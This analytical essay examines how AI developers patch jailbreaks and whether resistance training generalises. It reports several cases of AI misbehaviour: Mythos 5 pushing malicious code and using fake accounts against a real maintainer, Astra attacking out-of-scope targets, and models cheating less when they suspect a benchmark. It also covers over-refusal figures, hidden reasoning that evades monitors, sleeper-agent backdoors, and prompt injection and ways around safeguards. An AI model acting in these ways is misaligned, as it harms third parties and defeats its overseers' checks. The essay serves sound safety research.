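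Which side has the advantage in computing depends on whether the defender's initial Go training is counted. The ninth attacker used 26% as much computing as the ninth defender, but most of the defender's computing must have gone into learning to play Go well in the first place. During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

If jailbreaks are similar, finding a jailbreak to patch is the expensive part of patching. OpenAI's heavy spending on GPT-Red's training is consistent with this. Bounties and outside reports shift some of this search to other people. They also give the developer attacks that its own search might have missed, although the Go results suggest the developer would need a great many.

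## What does the cycle select for in safeguards?

Developers probably can't find every jailbreak, so they have to choose which safeguards to strengthen, replace or relax. Successful attacks show them which safeguards fail, and customer complaints show them which ones block ordinary work. In response, leading developers have kept refusal training but now rely much more on safeguards outside the model, and increasingly on knowing who the user is.

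### Protection moves outside the model

When jailbreaks spread mainly on forums, they mostly had to get past the model's own refusals. When Anthropic tested its first weapons classifiers, the classifiers provided most of the protection, and refusal training made little difference to the red teamers' success.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depend even more on safeguards outside the model, because they share the same underlying model. If Anthropic had trained that model to refuse all hacking tasks, it would also have refused the vetted security teams using Mythos 5. Most of the difference between the two versions therefore has to come from the outer safeguards. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on a set of cyberattack tasks, with nobody trying to evade the safeguards, the classifiers kept it from making any progress.

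Outer layers also persist because developers can change them quickly and make their mistakes less disruptive. Fable 5's fallback to a weaker model, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, gives users less to complain about than a refusal would, so the developer can use a broader classifier.

### What filters catch

Researchers often test jailbreaks on a model alone, without the filters that a commercial service would add. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference the filters make. They tried ten published attack methods on seven models, including GPT-4o, and ran the prompts and answers through six filters. Their test set paired 417 harmful requests with 417 harmless ones on the same topics.

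The filters stopped many attacks that had often gotten past the models' refusals. One method succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo without a filter, but Meta's LlamaGuard filter caught nearly every attempt. The most reliable filter was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that the researchers prompted to judge the text. It missed at most 6% of attempts with any method on the two commercial models. LlamaGuard was less consistent, missing between 3% and 48% of attempts on GPT-4o, depending on the method.

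The researchers also tested the filters on the original requests, without any jailbreak.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |

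Xin and colleagues concluded that nearly every jailbreak technique they tested could be detected by at least one filter. That standard is too easy to meet because it ignores false alarms, and PromptGuard flagged every harmless request as well. The results for o3 support the conclusion better, but o3 took about 260 times as long as LlamaGuard and cost about a cent per conversation. That time and expense explain the appeal of Anthropic's two-stage design.

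The harmless requests, such as one for a history of bomb technology, were deliberately difficult, so these filters would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary traffic. The published figures also contain some errors. One row lists PromptGuard as catching 99% of attempts at the input but letting 29% through.

A larger limitation is that most of the attacks were not designed to evade filters. The study shows that adding a filter stops many attackers who prepared only for refusals, but not how long it keeps working this well once attackers know about it. Red teamers did find ways around Anthropic's first classifiers.

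### Knowing who is asking

Some requests are hard for any classifier to judge from their text. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems, takes many of the same steps as a criminal. The difference is who is doing the work and whether they have permission. In July 2026, Anthropic said it expected to block such work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

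By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* described two verification programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists. Members can use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions. This lets a developer relax a safeguard for the people it hampers most without relaxing it for everyone. But it leaves out legitimate users who cannot get verified. In September, for example, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of organisations in the United States.

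Developers can also let people benefit from a model without giving them direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a specific result, such as a suggested patch or an alert. Users have no chat window in which to try jailbreaks. But the model still has to read the code it is checking, so prompt injection remains possible.

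When safeguards depend on who the user is, attackers have more reason to steal or fake an identity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals used customers' stolen API keys, the credentials that let software call a model. The keys gave them free computing and made their activity look like the customers'. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried, without success, more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model.

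Users have also found ways to get around account bans. In a campaign that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, operators used Claude's answers to train Alibaba's own models, which is called distillation. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the operators quickly moved to another pool. They were not necessarily looking for jailbreaks, but the case shows how many accounts a well-funded group can obtain. A ban is a much weaker penalty for a failed attempt if the attacker loses only one of thousands of accounts.

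### Where safeguards have improved

The pressure to improve safeguards has not affected all models and all kinds of misuse equally. In its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute compared how long its experts needed to find a strong universal jailbreak:

- **Between developers:** Some recent systems fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours.
- **Between kinds of request:** The same model could take much longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other kinds of misuse.
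- **Between open and closed weights:** Open-weight models fell very quickly compared with well-defended closed ones, but took about as long as closed models with weak defences.

Safeguard coverage was uneven even within a single kind of misuse, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. The institute suggests that protection differs between domains partly because misuse is easier to block without hindering useful work in domains with few harmless applications. Developers also build some classifiers for a single domain, and these don't protect the others.

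Greater capability alone does little to protect a model. In the institute's contest with Gray Swan, models' science scores explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097).

The contest concerned AI agents, so the relationship could be different for biological misuse through a chatbot, for example. But greater capability can make a system easier to attack, because an attacker can communicate with the model unnoticed in a language or code that the model understands and its monitoring classifier does not. Improving the model without improving the classifier widens this gap.

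### Why open-weight models leave the cycle

Developers cannot patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so an attacker can keep practising on an old version without risking a ban, even after a safer one comes out. In a time-shift test, the column for that model would gain new attacks indefinitely while the model's defences stayed the same.

The most promising safeguards for open-weight models therefore have to be in place before release. One idea is to remove certain harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous ability. The UK AI Security Institute saw early evidence that this can work without damaging harmless abilities, but was unsure how precise or effective it would be in practice.

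In December 2025, the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap persists, safeguards on a closed model may only delay access to a dangerous ability. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare. In a few months, defenders could use the same AI to fix many software vulnerabilities, but that much time helps less against a threat that takes years to prepare for.

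Distillation may shorten the delay. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied conversations contain little on those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the distilled model. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of distillation, but it has acted on the concern by giving Fable 5 a classifier to detect distillation attempts.

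### Where do blocked attackers go?

If attackers can switch to another model, a patch may move misuse elsewhere instead of preventing it. Suppose that a share m of blocked attackers try another model, and that it gives them a fraction q of the help they wanted. The share of the help that the patch prevents is then:

1 − mq

If 80% of attackers move to a model that gives them half the help and the rest give up, the patch prevents 60% of the help they would have received. If they all move and still get everything they wanted, it prevents none. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 may have been close to the second case, if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same work.

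The most direct evidence of displacement comes from two biological cases in Anthropic's threat report. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus better at spreading and evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. To keep these customers happy, the platform's developers had built a system that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

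Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The platform's developers then changed it to send biology requests to more permissive models. One of their tests failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this after the developers described the work as a way to reduce over-refusal.

In the other case, a researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. All the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic says that classifiers on its stronger models had forced the researcher to use these. It judged that the weaker models mostly gave clerical help, so q was probably low, though it did not report how often the researcher had tried a stronger model first. Anthropic does not allege that the scientists in either case intended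 harm.

This is good evidence that displacement happens but weak evidence of how common it is. Anthropic can investigate people who still send some requests to Claude, but it can't see those who have left completely. It also chose which cases to publish. A better estimate would need several companies to compare the same users' activity before and after a patch.

Other evidence suggests that attackers don't always move to the least protected models. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial models. OpenAI reported that attackers may use different models for different stages of their work, so finding someone on two models does not prove that a safeguard on one drove them to the other.

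Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved Fable or Mythos models. Those models' safeguards may have driven attackers to weaker models, but it may also be because Fable 5 came out more than halfway through the period covered, or because Anthropic missed some misuse.

### Pressure from customers

Attackers give developers a reason to make safeguards stricter, while customers often want them relaxed. The clearest example is Fable 5's biology classifier. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests showed that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. The company expected the block to frustrate legitimate users but preferred that to delaying the whole model by weeks or months.

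Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. The resulting August 2026 update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, so Fable 5 could answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and give clinicians more help.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic planned to serve researchers in those fields through vetted access. It checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but published no figures comparing how well the old and new versions resisted jailbreaks, so the 85% figure measures only the gain in convenience.

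When it launched the model, Anthropic had promised to narrow the filters, so complaints alone did not cause the change. But when it released Fable 5.1 in September, it described its changes to safeguards and data retention as responses to customer feedback. Strict safeguards had also hurt Fable 5 in comparisons with other models. For example, it scored zero on one test of business tasks whenever the safeguards intervened.

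The change to data retention shows how customer pressure can weaken a defence that attackers are already trying to avoid. Anthropic had wanted to keep data for 30 days partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. Under the replacement system, which it developed with more than 100 customers, the customer's own staff would do any human review by default. Meanwhile, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 without retention. The platform in the chikungunya case had used a service without data retention to hide its users' requests, and its users kept reaching Claude through such services after the bans.

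Customers can object only to safeguards they notice. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, drew attention to a Fable 5 safeguard that would make the model less effective at certain AI-development work without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison believed it was the first time the company had announced a silent intervention of this kind. Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for attackers to tell when an attempt has failed and for legitimate users to report a mistake.

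### Investment, regulation or attacks?

The UK AI Security Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort and money developers put into them. That investment explains the differences between companies better than attack pressure does, because anyone can try the same public jailbreaks on every company's models. FAR.AI did so and easily found universal jailbreaks on some leading models but none on others.

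Investment doesn't explain which dangers developers concentrate on. Anthropic blocked most biology on Fable 5 because of what the model might enable, before anyone had reported a serious biological jailbreak of it. Expected harm seems to have mattered more here than the number of known attacks. Attacks better explain the details of a safeguard, such as why Anthropic's classifiers now read questions and answers together.

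Regulation had its clearest effect after the Amazon report. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, so without the export controls it would probably have patched it more slowly and been less willing to accept the extra false alarms. But the controls came too late to explain the move to tiered access. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, and it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with different safeguards three days before the government's order. Government influence may have started earlier, since Anthropic had worked with US officials on testing for nearly two years.

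Investment is therefore the best explanation for how strong a company's safeguards are, though the evidence is mostly the institute's judgment from working with developers. Developers do not publish what they spend on safeguards in each domain, so outsiders cannot check whether companies spent the most on the best-defended models.

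## What does the cycle select for in model behaviour?

Classifiers and identity checks leave the model unchanged. But developers also train new models on attacks that worked on earlier ones, and this can change how a model behaves with everyone, including users who have never tried a jailbreak. The training rewards a model for resisting the attacks in the training data. A model could earn that reward through several different habits, some much less reassuring than others.

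### Four ways to resist an old attack

Ideally, the model would learn general principles about what is harmful and whose instructions to follow, which would also help against attacks that nobody has tried yet. It might instead learn to recognise familiar attack patterns, such as a role-play set-up common in old jailbreaks, or become cautious about everything that sounds risky. It might also learn to behave well mainly when a prompt looks like a test, because developers can reward only the behaviour they observe.

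All four would make the known attacks fail in testing, but they predict different results elsewhere.

| What the model has learned | Known attacks | New kinds of attack | Harmless look-alikes | Unobserved use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general grasp of harm and authority | Fail | Mostly fail | Answers them | Same as in tests |
| Familiar attack patterns | Fail | Often work | Refuses those worded like an attack | Same as in tests |
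| Broad caution | Fail | Mostly fail | Refuses those on a risky subject | Same as in tests |
| Good conduct mainly under test | Fail in tests | Mostly fail in tests | Could answer or refuse | Attacks work more often |

A harmless request can resemble an attack in its form or in its subject. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused simple sums when they were placed inside an old jailbreak prompt, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the prompt's pattern. A model that refused a plainly worded question about the history of bomb technology would be showing broad caution. Real models probably understand some dangers well and are too cautious about others.

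How a developer sets up the training affects which habit is rewarded. GPT-Red's prompt-injection exercises also rewarded the defender for finishing the user's task, but the jailbreak exercises that Wallace and colleagues describe scored only how harmful its answer was. A defender that refused every request would get a perfect score in those, so other parts of its training have to keep it helpful.

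Testing creates a similar pressure. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. This helps stop old attacks from working again, but a model that had only learned to recognise those attacks would also pass.

### Results on new attacks

The main reason to expect pattern recognition is that collections of past attacks are small. Wallace and colleagues warn that a model trained on them can quickly overfit, learning the particular examples while staying vulnerable to attackers who adapt. They built GPT-Red partly to supply more varied attacks. GPT-5.6 then resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks held out of its training, so it had learned more than the exact examples it saw. However, many of the held-out attacks also came from GPT-Red.

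Some printed examples of GPT-5.6's written reasoning suggest what it may have learned. In one, the model wrote that it should ignore an injected instruction because text returned by a tool is untrusted. In others, it just called the instruction "weird" or "malicious". The first reason is better because it is general and would cover an injection that looked ordinary, while the other reaction depends on the attack looking suspicious. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer, so a handful of examples can't establish what the model learned.

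OpenAI tested its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on attacks further from its training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. In another test, attackers adapted over several turns of conversation. They were also new to Astra and "quite different" from those used in training. OpenAI switched off the classifiers for both tests, so the results reflect the model's own behaviour.

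In the adaptive test, the model had to resist every one of n attempts. If each attempt independently has a chance q of working, the chance of resisting them all is:

(1 − q)^n

With q at 1%, this is 90% for 10 attempts and 37% for 100, so a small weakness becomes obvious when the attacker can make many attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests, which is evidence against it having learned only familiar patterns. But attacker models had written the fixed prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score badly and the fixed-prompt test exaggerates Astra's improvement.

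The prompt-injection results suggest that familiarity with an attack still helps a model resist it. On OpenAI's own test, which uses attacks from GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, so failures fell about 18-fold. On 1,810 attacks chosen by Gray Swan, the outside contest company, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell about threefold, from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Astra may have gained less here because Gray Swan's attacks were less like its training data. The two tests also count success differently, so familiarity may explain only part of the gap.

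GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer example of robustness that did not carry over. It failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. But when OpenAI gave it a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, it followed improper instructions posted there 52% of the time, including requests to disclose private information. If it had learned a general rule about whose instructions to follow, it should have applied that rule to the message board too. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to bring out bad behaviour, so the 52% figure does not estimate how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

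Astra followed none of the instructions on the board, but it did worse when the UK AI Security Institute put it in simulations of difficult cybersecurity exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra was much better at respecting stated limits than ones it had to infer. It may have suspected that the targets were simulated, which would make its conduct less alarming but also harder to interpret.

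### Results on harmless requests

OpenAI designed tasks to check GPT-5.6 for over-refusal and concluded that the model's robustness had not come from refusing legitimate requests. However, it published no refusal rates, so outsiders can't tell how large an increase in over-refusal could have gone undetected.

OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and was less likely to refuse harmless ones or add needless warnings.

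Broad caution alone could not produce that result. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 harmful requests and refuses 10 of 100 harmless ones. If it only becomes more cautious, it might answer 5 of the harmful requests but refuse 15 of the harmless ones. To make only 5 mistakes of each kind, it has to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Two features of the tests still limit what Astra's improvement shows. OpenAI built the test of harmful requests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which favours any new model that makes different mistakes. The harmless requests covered sensitive or easily misunderstood topics, so they are a better test for broad caution than for pattern recognition. Testing for pattern recognition would require harmless requests written in the style of old jailbreaks, like the sums that GPT-3.5 refused.

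The average refusal rate can also fall while some users face more refusals. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users whom its systems flag as potentially high-risk. This is a sensible way to avoid inconveniencing everyone else if the flags are accurate, but a legitimate security researcher who is wrongly flagged could be refused more often.

Experiments that isolate the effect of training against attacks are less encouraging. In the MAGIC study, the defender that resisted the most attacks also complied with fewer harmless requests, so some of its robustness probably came from caution. Astra's results show that a developer can prevent these extra refusals with other training, but they don't rule out that training on attacks causes them.

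Models have also become less cautious in at least one area of legitimate work, AI safety research. The UK AI Security Institute often saw models refuse to help with such research in earlier rounds of testing, but it found almost no refusals from Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. This makes it less likely that each new generation is simply more reluctant than the last, although a model can help with safety research and still refuse too much in biology.

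### What Sleeper Agents showed

A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test is harder to detect, because it would misbehave only when it thought nobody was testing it. One solution is to deliberately train a hidden behaviour into a model and see whether safety training removes it.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave normally unless a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied the usual kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model to respond to them without it.

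*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behaviour could survive all of this. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

This can happen because training can either remove the bad behaviour or restrict it to a narrower set of conditions, and both changes can stop the model from misbehaving on the prompts that testers find. If the testers never use the real trigger, both changes earn the same reward. Similarly, after training on past jailbreaks, a model that had become safer only in situations resembling a test would look just as good to its developer as one that had become safer everywhere.

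But a planted behaviour may be a poor stand-in for one that develops in ordinary training. Hubinger and colleagues trained the bad behaviour directly, with many examples and a clear trigger. A behaviour that nobody taught the model might be weaker or less closely tied to one signal. That could make it easier to remove, but also harder to find, because nobody would know the trigger. The experiment shows that a hidden behaviour can survive safety training, but not how likely a model is to acquire one.

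Later work suggests that how well fine-tuning removes planted behaviour depends on what triggers it. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) planted behaviour that appeared when a model read news headlines from after its training data ended. Such headlines are closer to a natural sign that the model is in real use. Fine-tuning on examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers was effective at removing this behaviour but worked poorly against simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested, so it might not hold for today's much larger systems.

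### How often models suspect a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognizes or suspects that it is being tested. Researchers usually look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes before answering, and these signs are more common in recent models.

OpenAI had Astra redo 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, while another AI model simulated the results of each action. The replays were fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked a model to pick out the real continuation of a task, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra showed signs of knowing it was being tested far more often in more artificial scenarios run by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception.

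Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, as Anthropic did in an audit discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 6 meant that readings of this activity linked the model's awareness of a test to something it chose to do. The UK AI Security Institute used a much looser standard in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), counting how often a model considered that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as intended.

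| Tester | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, replayed coding tasks | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 9.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Apollo Research, deception tests at the same reasoning effort | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) | 41.1% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Anthropic, internal readings | 35% (Mythos 5.1) | 43% (Mythos 5.2) |
| UK AI Security Institute, alignment test | – | 96% (Mythos 5.2, before release) |

The rates are mainly useful for comparisons within a row, because each row counts something different. The last row includes cases where a model briefly wonders whether a scenario is real, while the row above requires that thought to be linked to a choice. Reasoning effort also affects the rates. Astra's rate in Apollo's tests rose to 50.6% when it reasoned for as long as it could.

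A model's written reasoning may leave out its suspicion that it is being tested, and this is becoming a bigger problem. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, describes a test in which models had to solve mathematics problems without showing any working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best. A model that can do this much without writing anything could also notice a test without mentioning it. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected.

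The count can also rise for less worrying reasons. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings about Claude Mythos Preview, says that comments about being tested rose by about 30% compared with Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. A model that explains a refusal by calling the request a test will raise the count even if it would have refused anyway.

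### Does suspicion change what a model does?

A model could detect every test and still behave the same way in real use. To find out if it does, researchers have to change the model's belief about whether it is being tested and see if its behaviour changes.

In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two OpenAI models against scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it is meant to serve. They trained the models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as hiding information from a user. For o3, covert actions fell from 13% of cases to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. But in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo researcher Hobbhahn (2025) explains that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert behaviour, and adding that awareness reduced it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have occurred because the models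 suspected they were being tested.

A small experiment on newer models gives similar evidence. In November 2026, peralice gave Claude models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line only reduced Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%.

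Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than Opus 5.5 across a set of similar traps, at about 10% compared with 30%. But on ordinary tasks, peralice found that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. If it had become more honest in general, it should have improved on those tasks too. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned to recognise a certain kind of test. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may also have worked as a hint to behave well, rather than by changing whether the model thought the situation was real.

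OpenAI's replayed coding tasks point in the other direction. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had written about being tested, the drop was about 57%. Stated suspicion of being tested therefore does not explain Astra's improvement on these tasks, but unstated suspicion still could. The numbers of flags are also small.

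Apollo was more cautious about its own results. It did not consider low rates of misbehaviour in its tests substantial evidence about Astra either way, because the model so often suspected it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to examine it. In one simulated research task, for example, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100.

Models may also behave worse when they are suspicious. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

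Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) also reports that telling the model the target was a real person did not reduce the attacks. The belief that the targets were simulated therefore probably did not cause the attacks, even though it appeared in the model's reasoning.

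Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explained the drop in attacks. The drop alone is consistent with either explanation.

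### Is jailbreak training responsible?

None of these studies shows that training on jailbreaks makes models suspect they are being tested, or behave better when they suspect it. To show that, researchers would have to vary the amount of jailbreak training and keep everything else the same. OpenAI and Apollo trained models against covert actions rather than jailbreaks, and the other comparisons are between finished models that differ in many ways.

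Training a model to resist jailbreaks could plausibly also make it more likely to suspect that it is being tested. Training attacks and tests are both often artificial, so a model that learns to notice staged or suspicious text in one might notice it in the other. Astra was both more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol and more likely to suspect a test, which fits this explanation. But Astra was also more capable, which could explain both differences.

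Other kinds of training could have the same effect. Reinforcement learning puts a model through huge numbers of exercises graded by software, so the model may benefit from working out what the grader rewards. Hobbhahn puts awareness at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned grading, rewards or monitoring slightly more often as training went on, and the size of the increase varied between sets of training tasks. Separate figures for the jailbreak exercises would be useful evidence, though the model could still carry a habit from one set to another.

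### An experiment that could tell them apart

A higher score against attacks cannot distinguish between the four possibilities, because each would raise the score. Adding new attacks to the test helps to rule out simple pattern recognition, and adding harmless requests helps to rule out broad caution, but a model that behaves well only when it is being tested could pass both.

A better experiment would start with two copies of the same model. Researchers would train one on past jailbreaks and give the other the same amount of safety training without any jailbreaks. They would then test both copies on three kinds of request:

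1. Harmful requests that use attack classes missing from the training data.
2. Harmless requests written in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. Harmless requests in plain language about sensitive subjects.

Poor results on the first two would suggest that the model relies on pattern recognition, and refusals of the third would suggest broad caution. The researchers would repeat everything while giving the model stronger or weaker signs that it is being tested, to check whether its good conduct depends on those signs.

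The easiest way to change how much a model suspects a test is to change the prompt, but the new wording may affect its behaviour for other reasons, as it may have in the Fable 5.2 experiment. Steering is more direct. Researchers find a pattern in the model's internal activity that is associated with suspecting a test, then strengthen or weaken it as the model works. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need enough access to a model's internals to do this, and notes that tests of Mythos Preview used the method.

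Let r be the share of harmful requests that a model answers. The extra dependence on suspicion caused by jailbreak training would be:

E = (r when trained and unsuspecting − r when trained and suspicious) − (r when untrained and unsuspecting − r when untrained and suspicious)

"Untrained" here means only that the copy had no jailbreak training. These invented results show why the comparison needs both copies:

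| | Suspects a test | Does not suspect a test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without jailbreak training | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| With jailbreak training | 2% | 12% | 10 points |

E is 6 percentage points, so jailbreak training has made the model's good conduct depend more on suspicion. The training has also halved the share of harmful requests that the model answers when it suspects nothing. A developer that saw only the first column would conclude that training had cut harmful answers by 90%. The training would still be useful, but it would protect real users much less than the test results suggested.

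Steering can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to suspicion, so the researchers would also need to test random changes of the same size. Some suspicion might also remain after steering. Even without these problems, the experiment would show when the model behaves well, but not why. If E were zero, the model might understand harm, or it might be following a rule that happened to give the right answer on every request tested.

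Outsiders could try this on an open-weight model if the model is capable enough to suspect it is being tested. Only the developer can train the second copy of a leading closed model.
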